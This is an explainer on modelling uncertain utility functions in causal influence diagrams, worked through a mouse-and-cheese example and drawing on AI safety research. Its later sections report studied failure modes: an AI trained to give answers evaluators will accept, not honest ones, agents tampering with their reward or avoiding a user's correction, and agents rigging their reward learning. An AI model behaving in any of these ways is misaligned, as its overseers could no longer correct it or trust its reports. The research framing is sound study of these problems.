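# Representing uncertainty about an agent's utility function in causal influence diagrams

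## What is a causal influence diagram, and where does the utility function sit in it?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, what the agent can observe or affect, and what it is trying to maximise, and the arrows represent cause and effect. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a trained machine-learning system. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out how an agent would behave and which parts of its surroundings it has reason to influence. The standard diagram contains one utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is for the agent, and the modeller knows this function.

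The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in the mid-1970s. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) recall that a single diagram replaced clumsy work with decision trees. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later used graphs to develop a mathematics of cause and effect, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) combined with influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives*. Decision analysts had drawn the diagrams to help someone choose well, but Everitt and colleagues used them to predict what a system trained towards some objective will do.

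### The mouse as a causal network

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that can be drawn as a diagram. A mouse starts at the centre of a small grid, and cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or misses it. S is the position of the cheese, D is the mouse's move, and T is the result.

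The position of the cheese influences the move, so an arrow runs from S to D. Whether the mouse gets the cheese depends on both the position and the move, so arrows run from S and D to T. This is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every arrow has a direction and no route along the arrows leads back to where it began. The parents of a node are the nodes with an arrow into it (T has two, S has none), and its descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following arrows.

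The numbers come separately. Each node gets a conditional probability distribution, which is a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. For S the table is simply one half each. For T it gives probability 1 to getting the cheese when the move matches the position, and 0 otherwise. For D, suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The graph and its tables together form a Bayesian network, and the probability of any complete course of events is the product of the entries along the way:

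P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D)

| Cheese lies (S) | Mouse moves (D) | Mouse gets cheese (T) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| left | right | no | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| right | right | yes | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| right | left | no | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

A Bayesian network is causal if its arrows represent direct causes, which matters when someone intervenes. Suppose an experimenter picks up the mouse and puts it down on the left, regardless of what it has seen. This intervention is written do(D = left). We compute its effect by replacing the table for D with the fixed value "left" and leaving every other table unchanged. The mouse then gets the cheese only if the cheese is on the left, which has probability 0.5. If an onlooker merely sees the mouse go left, the table above gives a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 that it gets the cheese. The two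 probabilities differ because the mouse's own choice is evidence about where the cheese is, while the experimenter's placement is not. Pearl calls this operation surgery, which *Causality, mediation and time* explains as removing the arrows into the node and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

An intervention can also replace one probability table with another, for instance by putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model changes in a system's environment this way in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about weather reports and begins to receive reports from hotter countries.

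David Heckerman and Ross Shachter objected in 1995 to taking interventions as a starting point, because some, such as intervening on a person's sex, have no clear meaning. They proposed that modellers draw each possible intervention as an explicit decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reviews the dispute. The objection has little force in the mouse example, since someone can move the mouse or the cheese by hand.

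Even without any numbers, the graph can be used to work out which variables can carry information about which others, by a rule called d-separation. In a slightly changed version of the example, the mouse cannot see the cheese and can only smell which side it is on. If O is the smell, the arrows now run from S to O, from O to D, and from S and D to T. Three patterns occur along the paths of this graph.

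- The path S → O → D is a chain. The position of the cheese tells an onlooker something about the move, until the onlooker knows what the mouse smelled. After that, the position adds nothing.
- The path O ← S → T is a fork. The smell is informative about the result because both depend on the position of the cheese, and knowledge of the position cuts the connection.
- The path S → T ← D is a collider, and it behaves the other way round. No information passes along it until the onlooker learns T, or some descendant of T. Someone who hears that the mouse went left and got the cheese can infer that the cheese lay on the left.

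A set of observed variables d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them. Here O d-separates S from D: it blocks the chain, and the path through the collider stays blocked as long as T is unobserved. If two nodes are d-separated, they are independent whatever the probabilities in the tables. But if they are not d-separated, Everitt and colleagues note in the 2019 paper, they are dependent for some choice of probabilities, which need not be the actual one. For example, if the mouse ignores what it smells and moves at random, S and D are independent even though the chain between them is open.

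### Decisions, information links and policies

So far, the model treats the move of the mouse that sees the cheese as a random event with its own probability table. A causal influence diagram treats the move as a choice. The modeller sorts the variables into decisions, chance variables and utilities, then removes the tables for the decisions and keeps the rest. A tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, makes the same change to a textbook network of rain, a sprinkler and green grass. Once the sprinkler becomes a decision, an agent chooses how the sprinkler responds to rain, and the probability tables for rain and grass stay the same.

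In the mouse's diagram, D is a decision, which most authors draw as a square, and S and T are chance variables, usually drawn as circles. A new node U, often a diamond, holds the utility, and an arrow runs from T to U. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, introduces the formalism with a diagram of the same shape. That diagram shows a one-step Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, with a state, an action, a next state and a reward.

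An arrow into a decision is also an information link, which marks something the agent knows when it decides. The arrow from S to D therefore means that the mouse knows S when it chooses its move. Without knowing S, the mouse would get the cheese at most half the time, however it moved.

A policy fills the gap left by the erased table. It is a rule that gives the probability of each decision for each state of what the agent observes, such as "Go towards the cheese with probability 0.8". The policy contains exactly the numbers that were in the table for D, but they now describe one option among many that the mouse could have adopted, rather than a fact about how the mouse works. In a 2019 footnote, Everitt and colleagues connect this change to a distinction made by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A causal graph can represent the physical stance, which explains a system by its workings, and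 an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance, which explains it by its goals.

With a policy in place every variable has a table again, and one can compute averages. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The expected utility of the policy is the sum of the utilities, each weighted by its probability:

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability q has expected utility 2q − 1. The optimal policy is always to go towards the cheese, which gives an expected utility of 1. Always going away gives −1, and always going left or tossing a coin gives 0. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum. For example, the diagram for a mouse that also dislikes effort could have a second utility node with an arrow from D.

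### The graph and the numerical model

The diagram thus represents the utility function in two places. The arrows into U, which are part of the graph, determine which variables the utility may depend on. The actual numbers, +1 and −1, are in the table of U, which is part of the numerical model. Formally, that table is a conditional probability distribution like any other, and for each outcome it puts all the probability on a single number. The operations-research literature uses the same division. In *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), the arcs into a value node mark the attributes of a utility function, and the function maps each combination of their states to a real number.

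Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish the "CID graph" from the "CID model", and the distinction matters a good deal when the utility function is uncertain. The mouse's graph fits a mouse that wants cheese, but it fits equally well a mouse that dislikes cheese, with −1 for getting it and +1 for missing it, or one that doesn't care and gets 0 either way. The policy of going towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has expected utility 0.6 for the first mouse, −0.6 for the second and 0 for the third. The best policy for the first mouse is to approach the cheese and for the second is to flee, while all policies are equally good for the third.

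The graph still carries information, because each missing arrow rules out a direct dependence. The mouse's graph has no arrow from D to U, so the direction the mouse walks can affect its utility only through the cheese. The weather example of Friedl and colleagues has no arrow from sunshine to U, because the developers have no measurement of sunshine and so cannot reward an answer according to whether the sun shone.

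It also matters where along the causal path the utility is attached. T depends only on S and D, so one could replace the arrow from T to U with arrows from S and D, and set the utility to +1 whenever the move matches the position. Every policy would keep the same expected utility, and the two diagrams would assign different utilities only under an intervention. If the experimenter removes the cheese just before the mouse arrives, the mouse gets −1 when the utility is attached to T, but still gets +1 when it is attached to S and D, because its goal was then to stand on the side where the cheese had been.

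The arrows into U are easier to get right if they come from outcomes that matter in themselves. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, gives the example of a headache pill. Taking it is worth more to someone with a headache, but only because it relieves headaches. If the utility in an influence diagram depends on relief, learning that the pill does nothing changes only the probability table for relief, and the utility function can stay the same. Leaving out a consequence requires a larger correction. In another of Vassend's examples, a person values orange juice and a medicine separately, then learns that together they cause a nasty side effect. The modeller then has to add a node for the side effect and extend the utility function to include it.

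### What the numbers mean

The choice of +1 and −1 was arbitrary, and 10 for cheese and 0 for no cheese would work as well. Multiplying the first pair by 5 and adding 5 gives the second pair. Every policy's expected utility changes in the same way (for the 0.8 policy, it goes from 0.6 to 5 × 0.6 + 5 = 8), so the order of the policies stays the same. In general, if a is a positive number and b is any number, a × U + b describes the same preferences as U. Economists and decision theorists say that a utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. The factor a must be positive because a negative factor would make an agent that prefers cheese prefer no cheese, and zero would make it indifferent between the two.

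The number 0.6 therefore means nothing on its own, and neither does the statement that one mouse has twice the expected utility of another. Ratios of differences between utilities do have meaning. We can see this by adding a third outcome, in which the mouse gets a crumb. If the crumb's utility is exactly halfway between those of nothing and the whole block (0 on the first scale, 5 on the second), the mouse is indifferent between a certain crumb and an even chance of the block. If it is above halfway, the mouse prefers the certain crumb, and no rescaling can change that. With only two outcomes there is no such ratio, so the only meaningful information in the utility function is which outcome the mouse prefers, if either.

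With several utility nodes, the same factor has to multiply all of them. Doubling the numbers for effort but not those for cheese makes the mouse lazier.

### Why one known utility function is a strong assumption

The utility function of a system that people build can be uncertain even when its developers wrote down the reward or loss used to train it, because a system can do well on its training objective while pursuing a different goal. Friedl and colleagues, who use the utility node for the training objective, study how to train AI systems to report honestly what they believe, including about things the developers cannot observe. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would mark as true, which score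 just as well as honest ones during training. The theorem does not estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a modeller who copies the training objective into the utility node of the finished system is guessing.

A modeller who did not build the system may have no utility function to copy into the diagram. For example, MacDermott and colleagues note that an observer may suspect a content recommender of trying to influence its users' preferences but have no clear idea in which direction. They therefore replace the single utility function with a set of candidates.

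Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in 2019 that their analysis assumes perfect rationality, which is almost never realistic. A perfectly rational mouse with a utility of +1 for getting cheese and −1 for not getting it would never go the wrong way, but this mouse does so a fifth of the time. An observer who is certain of the utility function must attribute those moves to error, while one who is less certain can consider other explanations, such as that the mouse is nearly indifferent or wants something the diagram leaves out.

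The agent may be as uncertain about its utility function as the observer is. Everitt and colleagues point out in the same paper that assuming an agent can pick an optimal policy means assuming it knows how the variables in the diagram depend on one another. This includes how U depends on T, which a young mouse that has never tasted cheese does not know.

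## How can a set of candidate utility functions be written into a diagram?

Suppose an observer is unsure whether the mouse wants cheese, doesn't care about it, or dislikes it. A diagram with a single table at U cannot represent this doubt. Instead, let the utility be θ if the mouse gets the cheese and −θ if it does not, where θ is +1, 0 or −1 for the three possibilities respectively. This θ is a utility parameter, and the set of values it may take is its range, Θ. Setting θ to +1 gives the utility function of the previous section. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability q has expected utility θ × (2q − 1).

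MacDermott and colleagues point out that three values are enough here, because with only two outcomes all that matters is which one the mouse prefers, if either. If the mouse also disliked effort, it would take more values to distinguish a mouse that would cross a room for cheese from one that would take only a single step.

Researchers have put such a parameter into the model in four ways: as a label on a set of separate diagrams, as a node that the agent observes, as a node hidden from the agent, and as a variable that controls the utility table. The choice determines who is uncertain and which questions the model can be used to answer.

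### A set of diagrams without a prior

MacDermott and colleagues define a parametric-utility CID as a set of CIDs, one for each θ in Θ, that differ only in the probability tables of their utility variables. In the mouse example, the set has three members, which share a graph and the tables for S and T. The parameter θ is not a node in any of the diagrams, and no value of θ is more probable than another.

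Here the observer is uncertain about the mouse's utility function. Each member of the set gives the mouse one definite utility function, and the observer calculates the mouse's best policy as if the mouse knew that function. The observer can use the set to check whether a claim holds for at least one candidate or for all of them. For example, no single policy is optimal for all three candidates, but if the observer could rule out dislike, always approaching would be optimal for both remaining candidates.

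The observer cannot tell from the set how likely the mouse is to want cheese, or how often to expect it to approach. For that, the observer needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each θ before any behaviour is seen. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor and Shane Legg used one in 2018 to infer whether an observed system is an agent or "just a device". MacDermott and colleagues don't use one, because they look for the candidate that best predicts the behaviour, however plausible it seemed beforehand. This also makes very large sets manageable, since nobody has to assign probabilities to their members. Θ can contain every utility function over some chosen variables, or every setting of a neural network's weights.

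### A preference node

An observer who does have a prior can put the parameter into the graph. In *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, Milch and Koller (2013) wanted to build a system to help analysts reason about international crises. In their fictional example, Iraq decides whether to buy anthrax and develop a missile to carry it, while the United States watches by satellite. Milch and Koller model Iraq's decisions with an influence diagram and solve it by finding the best action for each possible set of observations, working backwards from the last decision. Each decision then becomes a chance node that assigns probability 1 to the best action. Removing the utility nodes leaves an ordinary Bayesian network, which the other parties can use to reason about Iraq.

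This procedure implicitly assumes that every party knows what Iraq wants, because the tables for Iraq's decisions come from its utility function and become part of the probabilities that all parties share. Preference nodes relax this assumption. A preference node is a chance node with a prior and an arrow into a utility node, where it changes how the utility depends on the other variables. The decision-maker sees it before every decision, but the other parties cannot observe it. In the crisis example, a preference node represents Iraq's aversion to doing business with criminal weapons dealers. If the aversion is high, buying anthrax reduces Iraq's utility more.

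In the mouse's diagram, θ becomes a node with arrows to U and D. Suppose the onlooker's prior is 0.6 for wanting cheese, 0.3 for indifference and 0.1 for dislike. The indifferent mouse has no single best policy, so the modeller has to choose one for it, and here it tosses a coin. The onlooker can then predict that the mouse will approach with probability

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75

The same network supports conclusions about the world. Suppose the onlooker sees the mouse go left but cannot see the cheese. If the mouse certainly wanted cheese, the move would prove that the cheese was on the left. With the prior above, the probability is only 0.75, because the mouse may have been fleeing or may not have cared. Milch and Koller draw a similar conclusion in their example when the utility function is known. A fire at the old weapons plant suggests that Iraq is developing the missile.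 Developing it would be irrational without anthrax, and buying anthrax would be irrational unless Iraq had found that the American vaccine doesn't work. Doubt about Iraq's preferences would weaken this inference wherever an unusual preference could explain the same action.

Milch and Koller considered letting preference nodes take continuous values, so that the prior would be a distribution over the utility itself. They decided against it because a preference node is a parent of every decision, and the standard algorithms for solving influence diagrams could not handle continuous parents of decisions. An algorithm that stores a decision rule as a table needs a row for each combination of the parents' values. The mouse's table has six rows, for two positions of the cheese and three values of θ. If θ could be any number between −1 and +1, the table would need infinitely many rows. The rule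 depends on θ only through its sign, but an algorithm that fills in the table one row at a time would never finish. Discrete values avoid this problem and give what Milch and Koller call "coarse-grained preference models", in which Iraq's aversion, for example, can only be high or low.

### A hidden parameter

A preference node is wrong for the young mouse that has never tasted cheese, because that mouse does not know θ either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) shows how to draw this case for an agent that chooses a series of actions and receives a reward in each state. A hidden parameter with a prior has arrows to all the rewards and no information link to any decision. In the mouse's diagram, we keep the node θ, its prior and its arrow to U, and delete the arrow from θ to D.

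If the mouse moves only once, it can base its decision only on the prior. Over several moves it can learn, so Everitt and colleagues let later decisions depend on earlier states, actions and rewards, which carry information about the parameter. For a mouse that eats on Monday and chooses again on Tuesday, the modeller would add a link from Monday's utility to Tuesday's decision.

Everitt and colleagues also use the hidden parameter θ to represent a reward function that people have in mind and an AI system must infer from what they tell it. In this case, the system never observes the reward. It infers θ from the users' data using a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of data for each value of θ. The system cannot learn this likelihood from data within the model because it observes neither θ nor the reward. The designer therefore has to supply both the likelihood and the prior,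 and the inference is highly sensitive to both.

This encoding represents the agent's own uncertainty, so we can use it to predict how the agent will hedge and to calculate what it would gain by learning θ. The observer may be just as uncertain or may know more. For example, a breeder might know that every mouse of this strain loves cheese. To predict a young mouse, the breeder should set θ to +1 when calculating how much the mouse will enjoy the result, but should still calculate its policy from the mouse's prior. Replacing the whole model with the single diagram for θ = +1 would wrongly give the mouse the breeder's knowledge.

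### A mechanism variable

The three encodings so far treat θ as a fact that someone may or may not know, but one can also treat it as something to change. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) defines the mechanism of a variable as a new variable representing all possible mappings from its parents to it. If U can only be +1, 0 or −1, there are nine mappings from the two values of T to U. Three assign cheese a higher utility than its absence, three a lower one and three the same, so they fall into the same three groups as before. T, which has two values and depends on both S and D, already has sixteen mappings. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* calls assessing probabilities for a mechanism "formidable" in general.

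*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every variable in a model one mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable depends on its parents. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the decision rule. In the mouse's diagram, the mechanism variable of U holds θ, and an arrow runs from it to the decision rule, because a mouse that wants different things will adopt a different rule.

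This makes it possible to distinguish two interventions that look alike. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls an intervention pre-policy if it happens before the agents choose their policies, so that they can adapt, and post-policy if it happens afterwards. Suppose a mouse wants cheese and always approaches it, and an intervention changes θ from +1 to −1. If the intervention is pre-policy, the mouse adopts a policy of fleeing and has expected utility +1. If it is post-policy, the mouse still approaches, gets cheese it now dislikes, and has expected utility −1. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference with repeated trials. The mouse can learn and adapt to a change that applies in every trial, but not to one made in a single trial after its behaviour has settled.

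In Hammond and colleagues' version, each parameter variable, such as θ, takes one value with certainty, and all the agents know it. Including θ lets the modeller ask what the mouse would do if it wanted something else and, with a suitable experiment, can help to establish what the mouse wants. Hammond and colleagues also avoid the arbitrary coin toss for the indifferent mouse by describing rationality as a relation that may link one situation to several decision rules. For θ = 0, the model therefore returns every possible policy.

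The mechanism variable of a utility node does not always represent only the agent's preferences. In Kenton and colleagues' mouse example, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and its position is not a separate variable. The utility table therefore combines what the mouse wants with where the cheese is. When they change the probability to 0.1 and the mouse adapts, they intervene on the mechanism of U, but the mouse's taste stays the same. In the diagram used here, S includes the cheese's position, so a change in the mechanism of U is a change in what the mouse wants.

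Someone must also be able to make the change. Kenton and colleagues assume a well-specified procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including mechanisms. An experimenter might put a mouse off cheese by lacing the cheese with something that makes the mouse ill. A developer can change a reinforcement-learning system's reward and retrain it, but a policy that is frozen after training will not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues usually count the training process as part of the agent. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The method in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in the mouse example if someone has labelled the mechanism variables, but finds none in essentially the same model without the labels. They treat the utility as a hypothesis that an observer adds to the model to predict behaviour, and if it is only that, an experimenter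 cannot set it.

### Converting one encoding into another

The four encodings share the mouse's graph of S, D, T and U. They differ in whether θ has a prior and whether the mouse knows it.

| Encoding | Prior over θ? | Does the mouse know θ? | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric-utility CID | no | yes, in each diagram | Is this policy optimal for some candidate? |
| Preference node | yes | yes | How likely is the mouse to approach? |
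| Hidden parameter | yes | no | How will the mouse hedge? |
| Mechanism variable | not needed | yes, if the change is pre-policy | What would the mouse do if its wants changed? |

Fixing θ recovers a single CID from any of the four representations. For the set, this means picking the member with that value of θ. For the other three, it means deleting the node for θ and writing its value into the table for U. If θ was hidden from the mouse, fixing it also lets the mouse know what it wants, which is the mistake the breeder had to avoid.

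A modeller can turn the set into one larger CID by choosing a prior over its members. The modeller adds a node θ with the prior as its table, draws an arrow from θ to U, and combines the utility tables, so that the new table for U has the rows of the first diagram when θ is +1, those of the second when θ is 0, and so on. The modeller must also decide whether the agent knows its own utility function, which the set does not specify. If it does, an arrow from θ to D makes θ a preference node; otherwise the arrow is left out and θ is a hidden parameter.

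A mechanism variable comes closest to representing the set of candidate utility functions. If the modeller sets θ to each of its values in turn and lets the mouse adapt each time, the resulting models make up the parametric-utility CID. If the modeller instead gives θ a prior and still lets the mouse adapt to each value, the mechanism variable works as a preference node. The arrow then runs to the decision rule instead of to D, but this only changes how the rule is written, as three tables with two rows each instead of one table with six rows.

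### When the mouse knows θ, the problem splits

In the diagram with a preference node, the probability of a complete course of events is

P(θ) × P(S) × π(D | S, θ) × P(T | S, D) × P(U | T, θ)

where π is the mouse's policy. Now hold θ fixed at one value. The factors after P(θ) are exactly those of the ordinary diagram for that value, with the mouse following the part of its policy that applies to it. Call this part π_θ, and let V_θ(π_θ) be its expected utility in the ordinary diagram. Summing over all courses of events gives

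E[U] = Σ_θ P(θ) × V_θ(π_θ)

The expected utility is a sum with one term for each candidate, weighted by that candidate's probability. Because the mouse observes θ, it can choose the policy π_θ for each value of θ separately, and each π_θ appears in only one term. Maximizing the sum therefore means maximizing every term with positive weight, so a policy is optimal in the larger diagram exactly when π_θ is optimal for each candidate with positive probability. For a candidate with probability zero, π_θ can be anything.

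Let q₊, q₀ and q₋ be the probabilities that the mouse approaches when θ is +1, 0 and −1. With the prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1,

E[U] = 0.6 × (2q₊ − 1) + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × (2q₋ − 1)

The best policy is q₊ = 1 and q₋ = 0, with any value for q₀, and its expected utility is 0.7. A different prior would change the expected utility but not the policy, as long as neither +1 nor −1 has probability zero. An observer can therefore predict how each type of mouse will behave by solving the three small diagrams separately, and needs the prior only to combine the answers.

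The derivation works for any number of decisions, provided that the agent observes θ before each of them. If we delete the link from θ to D, the result fails. The mouse must now use one probability q for all three cases:

E[U] = (0.6 − 0.1) × (2q − 1) = 0.5 × (2q − 1)

The best choice is q = 1, which gives 0.5. This is the worst policy for the candidate with θ = −1, even though that candidate has positive probability. The best policy now also depends on the prior. If dislike were more likely than liking, fleeing would be best for the mouse.

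It also depends on the scale of each candidate. Suppose the modeller multiplies the utilities of the cheese-disliking candidate by 10. This doesn't change the candidate's preferences, so a mouse that knows θ behaves as before. For a mouse that doesn't know θ, the factor 0.6 − 0.1 becomes 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and fleeing becomes optimal. A modeller who hides θ must therefore decide how strong each candidate's preferences are relative to the others', even though the unit of a single utility function is arbitrary.

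The derivation also assumed that θ is independent of the rest of the world. If mice that dislike cheese tended to live where the cheese is on the left, the sum would still split by θ, but each term would contain P(S | θ) instead of P(S). The separate diagrams would then differ in their distributions over S as well as their utility tables, so they would no longer form a parametric-utility CID.

The agent may be able to change θ. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds there times one parameter, plus the number of rocks there times another. Each parameter is +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both parameters to +1 and then push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. The probabilities of the candidate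 utility functions then depend on the agent's policy, so they can't serve as fixed weights.

The dependence can be harder to see. *Agent Incentives* proposed training a content recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that the recommender would have no reason to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model commonly comes from past click data. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would differ, and so would the predicted clicks that the recommender maximises. The utility table, and through it the recommender's policy, thus depends on how recommendations influence people. The ordinary diagram looks the same with or without this dependence, but with mechanism variables it appears as an arrow into the mechanism of U. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust an analysis based on the graph alone only if no arrows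 lead into the mechanisms of chance and utility variables.

### What all four encodings leave fixed

The graph is the same for every value of θ and has no arrow from D to U, so none of the three candidates can describe a mouse that simply likes walking left. A modeller can include that mouse by adding the arrow. The other candidates still fit the new graph, because a utility function need not depend on all of its inputs, so adding the arrow is a weaker assumption than omitting it.

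The arrow from S to D stays too, so the mouse sees the cheese under every candidate utility function. To represent doubt about what an agent observes, Milch and Koller add one node that records whether the agent observes a variable and another that holds either the observed value or "unknown". An onlooker who is unsure of the mouse's eyesight could use both nodes along with a preference node.

The tables for S and T describe the environment and do not vary with θ either. An error in these tables can look like a preference. In the mouse example of Kenton and colleagues, the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the opposite way from its choice a quarter of the time. If every mouse wanted cheese and always chose the correct side, 0.75 of them would end up there, the same figure as the preference node produced for a mixed population on a dry floor. A modeller who suspects ice needs a second parameter,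 for the table that links moves to results. Everitt and colleagues include such a parameter in their diagram, separate from the one for the reward.

Finally, the mouse has the same beliefs under every candidate, and they agree with the modeller's tables. In the version where the mouse can only smell the cheese, suppose the smell always comes from the correct side. A mouse that loves cheese but believes the smell comes from the wrong side will always walk away from the cheese, and so will a mouse that dislikes cheese and has no such false belief. None of the four encodings can represent the false belief, so a modeller who uses them will attribute the behaviour to the mouse's preferences.

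Milch and Koller acknowledge this limit, as do Hammond and colleagues. Their models assume a common prior, so all agents start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they observe different things. Milch and Koller considered explicitly representing uncertainty about each agent's probabilities. But the modeller would then have to decide whether to include one agent's uncertainty about another's probabilities, and possibly an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

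## What does an agent do when it does not know its own utility function?

An agent that has no evidence about its utility parameter θ maximises the average of its candidate utility functions, weighting each by its prior probability. Expected utility is a sum, so it makes no difference whether we average over the candidates last or first. If U_θ is the utility function of candidate θ, then for any policy π

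Σ_θ P(θ) × E[U_θ | π] = E[Σ_θ P(θ) × U_θ | π]

The right-hand side is the expected value of a single averaged utility function, and the agent behaves exactly as if it knew that this function was its own.

The young mouse that has never tasted cheese does not know θ. If its prior is 0.6 for θ = +1 (it will like cheese), 0.2 for 0 and 0.2 for −1, the mean of θ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Its expected utility from approaching the cheese with probability q is then 0.4 × (2q − 1), which is highest at q = 1. The mouse therefore always approaches and has an expected utility of 0.4, just like a mouse that knew it liked cheese mildly, with θ = 0.4.

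In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note that this equivalence is well known for Markov decision processes, and that much AI research ignores uncertainty about utility. But the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot learn more about its reward function.

### What it is worth to learn θ

Suppose someone tells the mouse the value of θ before it moves. It approaches if θ is +1 and flees if θ is −1, and gets a utility of 1 either way. If θ is 0, it gets 0 whatever it does. Before hearing the answer it expects

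0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

The information is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. All of this gain comes from the one case in five in which the mouse dislikes cheese, where fleeing gives it +1 instead of −1.

Information that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. For example, a test might reveal only whether the mouse is indifferent to cheese. If the mouse is not indifferent, the odds are still three to one that it likes cheese, so it should approach. If it is indifferent, approaching is as good as anything else. The mouse would approach after either result, so the test would not change its decision.

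### Why the scales of the candidates matter

As the previous section showed, the scale of each candidate's utilities matters to an agent that doesn't know θ. If we multiply the third candidate's utilities by four, so that θ is +1, 0 or −4, the average θ becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the mouse avoids the cheese. The modeller can't learn whether −1 or −4 is right by watching mice that know they dislike cheese, because they avoid it in both cases. Adding a constant to one candidate's utilities doesn't change the agent's choice, because it changes the expected utility of every policy equally.

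The modeller could require every candidate utility function to have the same difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes. That changes −4 back to −1, and the mouse approaches again. But it also assumes that a mouse that dislikes cheese can't care more about it than a mouse that likes it, and nothing in the utility functions justifies that assumption.

Information is worth more with the larger scale. A mouse that knew θ would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4, while one that doesn't know θ avoids the cheese and has an expected utility of 0.2. Suppose the mouse can learn θ only by tasting the cheese and will face the same choice tomorrow. Tasting it today lowers today's expected utility from 0.2 to −0.2 but raises tomorrow's from 0.2 to 1.4, so the mouse should taste it.

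An agent without a prior needs a different rule. Maximin selects the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the candidates. With θ = +1, 0 or −1, a mouse that always approaches or always flees may get −1, while one that tosses a coin expects 0 under every candidate, so maximin selects the coin. Minimax regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each candidate, and selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. It also selects the coin at first, but multiplying the third candidate's utilities by four gives a policy of approaching only one time in five. Maximin still selects the coin after the multiplication, but adding a constant to one candidate's utilities can change its result. If we add 10 to all the third candidate's utilities, that candidate is never the worst case, and maximin allows any policy of approaching at least half the time.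 An agent without a prior therefore still has to compare utilities across candidates.

### Agents that can change their reward function

The mouse could learn about θ but not alter it, whereas an AI system may be able to do both. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function, which rewards the task the user has in mind, from the implemented one. The implemented reward function is typically a computer program that turns information about the world into the agent's reward. Users often correct this program over time, hoping it will come to match what they intend. For this to work, the agent must not alter the program itself or interfere with the corrections. If it does either, it has tampered with its reward function.

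In the grid of rocks and diamonds from the previous section, the user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the implemented reward function starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. It is corrected if the agent passes the square where the user stands. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent switches both parameters to +1 and collects everything.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that the result depends on how the agent treats its own later actions when planning. If it takes into account that a correction would change those actions, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though they will still serve its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Both kinds of agent treat their current reward function as known at each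 moment. The alternative is to make the agent uncertain about the intended reward function and let it learn that function.

### Learning that the agent can rig

An agent that is uncertain about its utility function can still act badly if it can influence what it will learn. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. A banker's rewards are easier to get, so the child would get 10 points as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. An agent that maximises the reward function it ends up with will ask the mother. Even if asking her loses the child a point under both reward functions, which makes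 it the worse action by either standard, the agent will still ask her because it ends up with 9 points instead of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average of the reward functions the agent expects to end up with, and *unriggable* if this average is the same under every policy. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like the one above, but it can still do harm. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

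The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's experience only reveals it. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, asking either of them is uninfluenceable, because the answer is settled before the child asks.

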